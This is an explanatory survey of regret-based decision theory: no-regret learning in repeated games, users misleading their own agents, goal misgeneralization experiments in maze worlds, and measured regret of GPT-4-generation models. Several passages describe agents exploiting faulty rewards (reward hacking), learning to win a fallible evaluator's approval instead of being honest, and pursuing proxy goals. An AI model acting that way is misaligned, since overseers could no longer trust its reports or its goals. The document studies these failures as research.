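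| Winner | first | second | first | second | first | second |

Each player wins three rounds and loses three, for an average payoff of 0. Against the same moves, any fixed action would have won twice, lost twice and tied twice, for an average of −2. Both players therefore have a regret of −2 per round, which is lower than the theorems require. They also do better than in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where both play each action with equal probability and average −2.

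*On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) studies two-player games in which each player has two actions and every Nash equilibrium requires both players to randomize. If a learner looks only at the opponent's average past play and the round number, and has the best possible regret guarantee, its probabilities need not settle at the equilibrium, even though average play may approach it. Someone who tests such an agent therefore can't assume that it will behave the same way later.

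### Cooperation counts as regret

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows most clearly how external regret affects cooperation. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Holding the other player's move fixed, the agent would gain 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. Every round in which the agent cooperates therefore adds at least 1 to its regret against always defecting, so

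$$\text{number of cooperative rounds} \;\le\; \text{total external regret}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 5, the bound for exponential weights limits total regret to about 833, so the agent can be expected to cooperate in at most about 8% of the rounds. With the learning rate from that bound, it cooperates in about 420 rounds if the other player always defects, and in about 330 if the other player uses the same algorithm. Two such learners each earn 1 per round for nearly the whole game, when they could have earned 3 by both cooperating.

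If the other player always cooperates, the agent cooperates only about 210 times. It averages 4.96 per round, while its trusting partner averages 0.06. Hartline gives the general result that a no-regret learner learns to best-respond to a player whose strategy never changes. If that player is weak or trusting, best-responding means taking advantage of them. A reward maximizer that knew the partner's strategy would do the same sooner, so minimizing regret doesn't protect people who don't defend themselves.

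### Counting the other player's reaction

A Tit-for-Tat player does defend itself, by copying the agent's last move. The two notions of regret then give opposite verdicts on the agent's behaviour. Over 10,000 rounds, the totals are:

| Agent's behaviour | Earns | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10,004 | 0 | 19,996 |
| Always cooperates | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

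External regret is computed as if the partner would have kept cooperating after a defection, so a cooperator accrues 2 per round for not defecting. Liu and colleagues use a form of policy regret in which the alternative strategy can change over time and respond to earlier moves. When both players use Tit-for-Tat, either can improve only by defecting in the last round, which gains 2 in total however long the game is.

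An agent that doesn't know in advance that its partner plays Tit-for-Tat can still learn to cooperate here by using the block method of Arora and colleagues, holding each action for 75 rounds at a time. A defecting block that follows a cooperative one earns 5 once and then 1 each round, or about 1.05 on average. A cooperative block that follows a defecting one earns 0 once and then 3 each round, or 2.96 on average. Blocks this long let the agent see that cooperating earns more. If it chooses the action for each block with a bandit algorithm, the paper's bound implies an average of at least about 2.8 per round over a million rounds.

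Against a player who always cooperates, this agent learns to defect, because a block of defection earns 5 per round and a block of cooperation earns 3. Low policy regret doesn't guarantee that learners will cooperate with each other either. Arora and colleagues define a policy equilibrium, which describes average play between agents with low policy regret as they measure it, and prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium. Mutual defection is therefore a policy equilibrium. An exponential-weights learner hardly changes its behaviour after a few cooperative moves, so its opponent has little to gain from making them.

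### Partners that no algorithm can learn to work with

It is easy to keep policy regret low against Tit-for-Tat because each of the learner's moves affects its play for only one round. No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that responds only to the learner's first move, because the effect of that move is permanent. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) raise the same difficulty for repeated games, and their published paper, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), shows that achieving no regrets is impossible if even one player is slightly responsive.

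*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that this can happen even with a partner who is willing to cooperate. In its opening example, Alice chooses between two actions and scores 2 if Bob matches her choice and 0 if he picks the other action. Bob also has a safe action that gives her 1 whatever she does. He may be a partner who plays the first action until Alice departs from it and then plays safe forever, or one who does the same with the second action. As in the problem of the two levers, Alice can't know which case she is in, and the wrong first move limits her to 1 per round from then on. If she flips a coin, she averages 1.5 with either partner, when the right choice would have earned 2.

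Their main theorem covers partners with whom past mistakes do no permanent damage. However badly Alice has played, if she commits to one action for ever, her long-run average will be what that action would have earned from the start. Bob is such a partner if he uses fictitious play, which means he best-responds to Alice's average past behaviour. But a fair trial of a new action then takes longer the longer the game has gone on. If Alice has played the first action for 1,000 rounds, Bob won't follow her to the second until she has played it more than 1,000 times, and she earns nothing in the meantime.

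For any learning algorithm Alice might use, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner who keeps lengthening these trials, so that she never finds out what her actions are worth in the long run. In a game where both players score 1 for choosing the same one of $N$ actions and 0 otherwise, her regret per round can be arbitrarily close to or higher than $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$, which is 0.32 with ten actions.

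Learning is possible if some fixed number of rounds is always enough to evaluate a strategy, whatever happened before. Tit-for-Tat meets this condition, but fictitious play doesn't, and neither do partners who never stop punishing a past move. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given the shared goal, which would rule out a Bob who lengthens the trials just to keep Alice uncertain.

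### What the 2026 results add

Liu and colleagues work out which restrictions are unavoidable when both players can react to the history of play. The alternative strategy in the regret comparison must not change too quickly, and neither it nor the opponent may have perfect recall. The influence of older events has to fade, and limiting the opponent's memory to the last round doesn't ensure this, because an opponent can keep punishing an old move indefinitely by copying its own previous move.

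Their most easily computed method requires this influence to be weak from the start. With two players, nothing in the history may reduce the probability of any of the opponent's actions by more than one eighth. Tit-for-Tat far exceeds this limit because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent within the limit can respond to a cooperative move by raising its probability of cooperating by at most about 7 percentage points. This increases the agent's payoff in the next round by less than 0.3, with smaller effects later, while cooperating reduces its payoff by at least 1. The guarantee is sound, but an agent that satisfies it should still defect in this game.

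Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions, provided that opponents remember a fixed number of rounds, change their strategies slowly, and always give every action some minimum probability. A Tit-for-Tat player who makes the wrong move 5% of the time qualifies. Against that player, always cooperating earns 2.85 per round and always defecting earns 1.2, so an agent with low enough regret must mostly cooperate. But the algorithm needs to know the opponent's full strategy after each round, including what the opponent would have done after histories that never occurred. Halving the regret also takes about 16 times as many rounds, for a given amount of change in strategies.

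Liu and colleagues also tested a simplified form of regret based on changing the strategy in only one round at a time. In 10,000 simulated runs of the Stag Hunt, minimizing this regret more often led both players to hunt stag, which is the better outcome.

Other researchers have extended policy regret to Markov games, where moves also change the state of the game. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that if the opponent always picks the most damaging reply to the agent's current policy, minimizing policy regret amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. An agent that accounts for reactions will therefore guard against a hostile opponent as well as cooperate with a friendly one. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers agents that see only part of the state. The opponent in its model reacts to the agent's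 last $m$ policies, so keeping one policy for $m$ episodes lets the agent observe the lasting reaction to it, as with the blocks above.

### An agent that plans over the whole game

A reward maximizer that knows its partner plays Tit-for-Tat cooperates until the last round and then defects. Two such reward maximizers can use threats to sustain cooperation. Hartline notes that equilibria of repeated games can sustain cooperation even when defecting is always better in a single round. These equilibria usually rely on a trigger strategy, in which the other players respond to a deviation by switching permanently to whatever holds the deviator's payoff lowest. In an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat is to defect forever, which leaves the deviator with a payoff of 1 per round.

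The same threat can support extortion. A planner could announce that it will cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, and that it will defect forever if the other player ever defects. A partner that gives in and always cooperates averages 1.5, which is half of what it would get from mutual cooperation but more than the 1 it would get by resisting. The planner averages 4. A reward maximizer that believes the threat will give in, and so will an agent that compares its long-run results from always cooperating and always defecting.

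A minimizer of external regret doesn't give in, because it treats the planner's moves as fixed and finds defecting better in every round. The Stackelberg cap implies that no opponent can average more than 1 against it in the long run. Because this agent ignores how others react to its moves, it misses the benefits of cooperation, but it also can't make threats or be swayed by them. If it could reward and punish, it could cooperate with a partner, but it could also keep prices high with a rival seller.

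Planning ahead doesn't always lead to cooperation. Liu and colleagues cite a classic result on repeated games with a known last round. If the one-shot game has a unique Nash equilibrium, the repeated game has only one equilibrium in which every threat is credible, and in it the players repeat the one-shot equilibrium every round. So two planners will defect in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma if they know when it ends and expect each other to reason this way.

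### Users who mislead their own agents

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, point out that a regret-minimizing agent never tries to punish or reward anyone. But its user can anticipate how other agents will react and exploit those reactions by giving the agent false information. Kolumbus and Nisan treat the users' reports as moves in a "meta-game", where each user's payoff is what they actually earn once the agents have learned to play with the reported values.

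In one example, two firms each use an agent to decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. In games of this kind, the average play of any regret-minimizing agents approaches the unique Nash equilibrium for the costs the agents are told.

| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
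|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm 1 gains by understating its cost. Its agent produces more than the firm's true cost alone would justify, but firm 2's agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the loss. If both firms choose their best reports, each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns less than if both had told the truth. The firms, as the agents' users, are then in a prisoner's dilemma, although their customers pay a lower price.

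Firm 1 would choose a quantity of 1/4 if it could commit to an amount and let its rival best-respond. A planning agent that knew the true cost and foresaw the rival's reaction would pick 1/4 without its user having to lie. The incentive to misreport arises here because the agent ignores reactions that its user can foresee. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this more generally for players with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Such a player gains by misleading its agent if it could do better by committing to a different strategy and has enough freedom in what to report.

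### Two auctions with opposite incentives

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. For example, a user might value the item at 0.4 and face a rival who values it at 0.5. If the user bids 1, they win but pay 0.5, which is 0.1 more than the item is worth to them. If they bid 0.4, they lose the auction and pay nothing.

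Kolumbus and Nisan show that this changes when both sides use exponential-weights agents. If the user tells their agent that the item is worth 1, the agent soon wins almost every round. The rival's agent then earns nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer 0.5 to a lower bid, and its bids stay spread from 0 to 0.5. In their simulation, the winner pays about 0.27 on average, so the user gains about 0.4 − 0.27 = 0.13 per round by exaggerating, while an honest report would have earned almost nothing. Users can therefore benefit from lying to their own agents, even though the auction still gives bidders no reason to lie to the auctioneer.

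A first-price auction has the opposite effect. The winning agent pays its bid, so it tries to bid just above its rival. The rival gains by raising its bid whenever it could win for less than its reported value, so the price climbs to about the lower of the two reported values. If a user whose true value is 0.4 reports 1 and the rival's reported value is 0.5, the user's agent wins at about 0.5 and the user loses about 0.1 per round. The user does better by reporting 0.4. People bidding for themselves in a first-price auction usually want to bid less than their true value, but with learning agents they can report it honestly.

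Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for mean-based agents, provided that their joint play converges to a single distribution of bids. They conjecture that the result holds for exponential weights without this condition. Agents with low swap regret reach the same price, because every correlated equilibrium of the first-price auction leads to it. Low external regret alone doesn't guarantee that price, as the bidders who alternated between 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 showed.

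Honest reporting also stops being the best choice in a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated exponential-weights agents in this auction and worked out what the agents' users should report. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat. The auctioneer then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both users had told their agents the truth, and the users keep the rest.

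## Training experiments on regret and unintended goals

A user can mislead an agent by reporting false values, but an agent can also end up with the wrong goal even when every reward it received in training was correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" earns about as much reward as one that has learned "go to the cheese". If someone then puts the cheese elsewhere, the mouse that learned "go to the corner" still navigates skilfully to the corner, which is now empty.

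Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Greater skill doesn't fix this failure and can make it worse, because a more capable agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively. The proposed remedy is to minimize the agent's largest expected regret across situations, as in Savage's rule for single choices.

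### Two theorems about rare situations

Designers often train an agent on many variants of an environment, called levels. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each level is a maze with its own walls, starting point and cheese location. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is revealing if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a true reward more than $C$ below the best possible. In an unrevealing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training there doesn't penalize the agent for pursuing the proxy.

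Suppose that revealing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after deployment, and that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall at which it may stop. The first theorem says that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy $\pi$ is best for the proxy goal after deployment and satisfies both

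$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon,$$

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

In other words, near-optimal expected reward in training is compatible with the wrong goal. The second theorem says that near-optimal minimax regret is not. If the largest expected regret of $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

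$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels.

Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, with no penalty for slow routes. If 1% of the training mazes are revealing, a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99, while one that always finds the cheese averages 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could produce either mouse. If 90% of the mazes are revealing after deployment, the corner-seeking mouse averages only 0.1. Its largest regret is 1, because it misses the full reward of 1 in every revealing maze. A mouse whose largest regret is at most 0.02 averages at least 0.98 on any mixture of mazes.

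The second theorem has a short proof. An agent that can see which level it is in could follow the best policy for that level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$.

The comparison is a little unfair to reward maximization, because a shortfall of at most 0.02 in every maze is much harder to achieve than an average shortfall of 0.02. Reward maximization would also work if training came within 0.0002 of the best average, since even if the whole shortfall fell on the revealing 1% of mazes, it would average only 0.02 there. An exact reward maximizer goes for the cheese if every revealing maze has positive probability. The danger comes from stopping training early, and the first theorem shows only that this may produce the wrong goal.

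The second theorem also depends on finding the levels with the highest regret. If the search can miss the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the bound on the shortfall grows to $\varepsilon + \eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the mouse's guaranteed average falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

The guarantee weakens further if the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose that in some levels a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two identical doors. As with the two levers, the lowest the agent can get its largest regret is 1/2. A mouse can then miss visible cheese half the time in all the other mazes and still satisfy the minimax-regret rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the rule to keep reducing regret in the remaining levels.

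### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The standard way to train an agent on many levels is domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. An agent that learns to earn as much as it can on those levels is maximizing expected reward. Regret-based environment design adds a second program, called the adversary or teacher, which looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, it has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

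The agent still learns by ordinary reward maximization, and only the distribution of levels changes. This fits the earlier result that minimizing regret and maximizing reward coincide under any fixed distribution.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* introduced unsupervised environment design in 2020. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which the teacher values all levels equally and therefore picks them at random. It also notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments, because computing it requires the best policy for each level. The 2020 method, PAIRED, instead trains a second agent and uses the gap between the two agents' rewards as an estimate of regret.

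Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that teachers that learn to build levels from scratch tend to produce too little variety. Later methods mostly did better by selecting from random levels. Prioritized level replay, from 2021, stores the random levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small random edits to stored levels, so one useful level can produce many similar ones. Sampling for learnability, from 2024, does not use regret. It scores a level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, and so favours levels the agent solves about half the time.

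### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds to test the theorems. In each, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. In the third, the mouse needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. A mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more keys than it can use.

| World | Unintended goal | Usual training levels | Revealing levels | Revealing share that domain randomization needed |
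|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on revealing levels. They compared domain randomization with ACCEL and a version of prioritized level replay that trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but couldn't turn an unrevealing level into a revealing one.

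Both regret methods need an estimate of regret, and the team tested two estimators. The first subtracts the agent's latest average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. The second subtracts the same average from the true maximum reward, which a graph algorithm computes from the maze's layout. Designers rarely have such an algorithm outside simple environments, so the second estimator shows how the methods could perform if better regret estimates became available.

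Domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal when too few levels were revealing. These agents did well in the usual levels and still reached the corner or the dish in revealing ones, so they hadn't simply failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret method learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were revealing, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with the true maximum learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested.

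At the smallest share of revealing levels, 1 in 100,000, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million random levels, of which only about 16 are revealing. The adversary has to identify one of these, store it and edit it to make more. If the original distribution had no revealing levels, neither regret method could create any. But when the team let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests, the agent learned the right goal even in that case. A designer therefore has to give the adversary some way of reaching the situations that matter, but does not need to know which ones they are.

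Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% revealing levels, it gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of revealing levels, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods did after 200 million. The longer runs matter for a fair comparison because the regret methods took about twice as much computing time per training step.

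Some of the results depend on how easily the agent could learn the wrong goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the mouse six copies of the information about the dish and one copy of the information about the cheese. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomization. Mice trained with the regret methods also still handled particular cheese positions badly.

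These are small worlds with a single stage of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's behaviour in new situations. So even if an adversary corrects an agent's goal in one stage, the next stage may change it.

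### A benchmark that hides what the agent never found

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the best reward yet seen. Ignoring random variation in rewards, the error in this estimate is

$$\text{true regret} - \text{estimated regret} = \text{best possible reward} - \text{best reward yet seen}.$$

The estimate is therefore too low wherever the agent has never done well. Suppose a mouse in a revealing maze spends most of its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one of the three chests. Its best reward and its latest average are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. In a usual maze, the same mouse once opened all three chests it had keys for and now averages 2.5, so the estimate is 0.5. The adversary keeps the usual maze and discards the revealing one, which would have corrected the mouse's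 goal.

The benchmark is easier to get right in the cheese worlds, because a mouse only has to reach the cheese once by chance to set it at its full value. An agent is much less likely to open three scarce chests quickly by chance. ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse by producing more of the misleading levels.

Mead and colleagues, who tested skill rather than goals, found a similar weakness in mazes where the mouse sometimes needs a key to get through a locked door. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly there with either of two common estimators. One compares the agent's predictions with the best reward it has seen, so the agent must have had at least one good run. The other averages how much better the agent does than it expected, but agents usually do worse than expected on hard levels.

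Their own estimator compares the total reward an agent expects during a run with the total it gets. If the agent at some point expects 0.9 and ends up with 0.2, it has probably missed a reward of about 0.7. This doesn't require the agent to have succeeded in that run, and it greatly improved level replay in the locked-door mazes. But an agent can be too optimistic about an impossible level, so the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. The method therefore wouldn't use a revealing maze to correct a mouse that has never reached the cheese in it. Learnability also gives such a maze a score of zero, because $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is zero.

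A second agent, as in PAIRED, could reveal what the first one missed, but only if it doesn't share the first one's habits. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a designer most needs a correct estimate in situations where the agent has never behaved well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding high-regret situations, but the Keys and Chests result suggests that a better search also needs a better benchmark.

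Replacing regret with worst-case reward would avoid the need for a benchmark, but it fails because an adversary that minimizes the agent's reward picks mazes where walls cut off the cheese and every policy earns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, impossible mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's store for most training mixtures. By comparison, about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner were impossible. The agents performed badly even in the usual levels. An impossible maze has zero regret, so an adversary with accurate regret estimates gains nothing by choosing it.

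### What happens when the reward itself is wrong

The second theorem assumes that the reward is correct in revealing levels. Suppose that, in one maze in 10,000, a fault gives the mouse a reward of 5 for touching a yellow tile. A mouse that ignores the tile and fetches the cheese gets 1, so its measured regret is 4 in that maze but only 0.0004 on average over all the mazes. Ordinary training could easily stop before the mouse learned to exploit the fault. A regret-seeking adversary, given the maximum reward for each maze, would keep selecting the faulty one until the mouse learned to go for the tile.

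Training on regret can make reward hacking more likely than ordinary training does, because it gives rare situations more influence on what the agent learns. This helps correct the agent's goal if the reward is right in those situations, but if the reward is wrong, the agent learns to exploit the fault. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward there.

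*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose reward comes from an evaluator who can make mistakes. It proves that the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest, even if every verdict in training was right. A regret-seeking adversary that relied on the same evaluator couldn't correct this, because an agent that always wins the evaluator's approval has no measured regret, even when the evaluator is wrong.

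### Worst-case regret over candidate rewards

A designer who doesn't trust the stated reward can list rewards that might be the true one and guard against the worst case among them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compares two ways to do this, with candidate rewards taking the place of unknown states. Maximin maximizes the worst-case reward, while minimax regret minimizes the worst-case regret. Because the agent faces one environment with several possible goals, hopeless levels are no longer the main problem.

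Suppose a delivery robot can take the road or cut across a lawn, and its designer forgot to say whether the lawn matters.

| Route | Reward if the lawn doesn't matter | Reward if it does | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lawn | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A robot maximizing worst-case reward takes the road, while one minimizing worst-case regret crosses the lawn, because it could lose 4 by staying off the lawn but only 3 by crossing it. If crossing a lawn that matters were worth −20, the regret-minimizing robot would take the road too, although if it could randomize, it would still cross about 14% of the time, as with the earlier disastrous gamble. Minimizing worst-case regret thus limits how badly the agent can exploit an omission in its reward, but doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting it.

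Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because worst-case reward leads to conservative policies, and because regret helps identify which questions are worth asking. Their method asks the user whether the reward for some action is at least a certain amount, and concentrates on uncertain rewards that affect the current policy or its strongest alternative. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, while about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The method asked about only 12% of the possible rewards, whereas a version that used worst-case reward asked about 68%.

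One question about the lawn is enough for the robot. The users in these experiments always answered correctly, and the true reward always lay within the initial bounds. If the designer's list leaves out the true reward, neither rule offers protection.

Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is also hard. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that it is NP-hard for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, when both the environment and its rewards may vary. They study designers who will learn which case is true shortly before deployment but can prepare only a few policies in advance. In their experiments, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. A designer who can settle the question about the lawn before the robot sets out could prepare one policy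 for each answer and reduce regret to zero.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use worst-case reward instead. They start from a reference policy that behaves acceptably and a stated reward that is only a proxy for the true one. They assume the two rewards have correlation $r$ in the situations the reference policy visits, and train the agent against the worst reward that fits this assumption.

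With rewards in standard deviations, let $P$ be the new policy's average proxy reward relative to the reference policy, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far its pattern of visits departs from that policy's. The improvement in true reward is then at least

$$rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that carries over to the true reward. The second covers everything the proxy leaves out, assuming these omissions are as damaging as possible in the places the new policy visits more often.

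If $r = 0.6$, a modest policy with $P = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.25$ improves the true reward by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A policy that exploits the proxy might reach $P = 2$ by behaving very differently, with $\chi^2 = 13$. Its bound is 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2, so the method selects the modest policy despite its lower proxy reward.

By maximizing worst-case reward, this method also minimizes the largest regret against a single comparator, the reference policy. The reference policy has the same average reward under every candidate reward function, so the policy with the best worst-case reward also has the best worst-case improvement over the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy guarantees an improvement of zero, so the method's guarantee is never worse than zero.

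Regret against the best policy for each candidate would work badly here, because the assumption doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits. Suppose the reference policy never opens a certain valve. Opening it might be worth anything from −100 to 100, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Either choice has a maximum regret of 100, so an agent that can randomize minimizes its maximum expected regret by opening the valve half the time. An agent that maximizes worst-case reward leaves it shut. When an untried action could be disastrous, counting every missed opportunity as regret pushes the agent towards experiments that a cautious designer would forbid.

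Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, a pandemic, blood glucose management, watering tomatoes and a language-model task. The traffic proxy rewards vehicle speed, although the true reward concerns commuting time, and the pandemic proxy leaves out political costs. They compared the method mainly with an earlier one that also penalizes departures from the reference policy. Agents trained with the new method had better worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the gain came from estimating more carefully how often each policy visits each situation, since the earlier method also improved with this change.

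Liu and colleagues didn't compare the method with worst-case regret, so the experiments can't show which handles reward hacking better. The guarantee also depends on $r$, which designers can't measure without knowing the true reward. The researchers chose $r$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case result. They acknowledge that too broad a set of candidate rewards can make an agent overly cautious. One remedy is to consider only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance between cars, but this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training.

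### Falling short and doing harm

A reference policy also lets the designer judge whether an agent has done harm, which regret against the best policy doesn't show. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that comparing an agent with the optimum can't separate disappointing results from damaging ones. It proposes comparing the agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed an agent.

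Suppose the outcome without an agent has a value of 50. If the best possible agent would achieve 100, an agent with a regret of 40 achieves 60, which is better than having no agent. If the best possible agent would achieve only 60, an agent with the same regret achieves 20, which is worse than having none. A limit on regret therefore rules out harm only if the limit is no larger than the improvement the best possible agent could make.

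Marklund and colleagues distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe by adding a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. If that value is 0 in this example, an agent that breaks a vase and lowers the total to 49 has undone 2% of the difference between the two reference points, and the agent that achieves 20 has undone 60%. Minimax regret does not make this distinction. It ranks an agent that achieves 20 where 60 was possible above one that achieves 55 where 100 was possible, although only the first leaves people worse off than they would be with no agent.

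## Measured regret of language models in repeated decisions

Developers rarely train large language models to minimize regret. The models learn mainly by predicting text and then from feedback on their answers. Researchers can still measure a model's regret by recording its choices and what each alternative would have earned. They have mostly measured external regret, which is calculated with everyone else's moves held fixed.

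### Testing for regret without mentioning it

Park and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4 generation, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the prompt listed the loss of every action in every earlier round, and the model replied with a probability for each action. The researchers instructed the model to use this history but didn't explain how or mention regret. In repeated games, they also withheld the payoff table and showed each model only what its own actions would have earned in past rounds, given what the other players did.

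No finite experiment can prove that regret per round goes to zero, so the researchers used two statistical tests. One counts how often the average regret fell from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least $s$ falls in $T$ rounds would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=s}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

Twenty-five rounds give 24 comparisons, and 18 or more falls would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The other test fits a curve on which total regret grows like $t^{\beta}$, so $\beta$ below 1 means that regret grows more slowly than time.

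A learner can pass both tests without meeting the definition of a no-regret learner. For example, if a learner's total regret after $t$ rounds is $5 + t/2$, its average regret falls in every round but never drops below 1/2, so it isn't a no-regret learner. It still passes the first test perfectly, and the second test gives it an exponent of about 0.84 over 500 rounds.

### Results for the GPT-4 generation

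GPT-4 passed in most cases when the losses were random or followed a straight or wave-like trend. Its regret was sometimes lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms, follow-the-regularized-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader. The second adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 did worse.

The results were similar in games. The researchers ran six standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, 20 times each, along with 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in every type of game, and GPT-4's regret was occasionally negative. A model can't have memorized the solution to a random game, so recall of textbook answers can't fully explain these results.

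Longer runs were less flattering. These are the estimated exponents for GPT-4o and the two algorithms over 500 rounds:

| Losses | GPT-4o | Regularized leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
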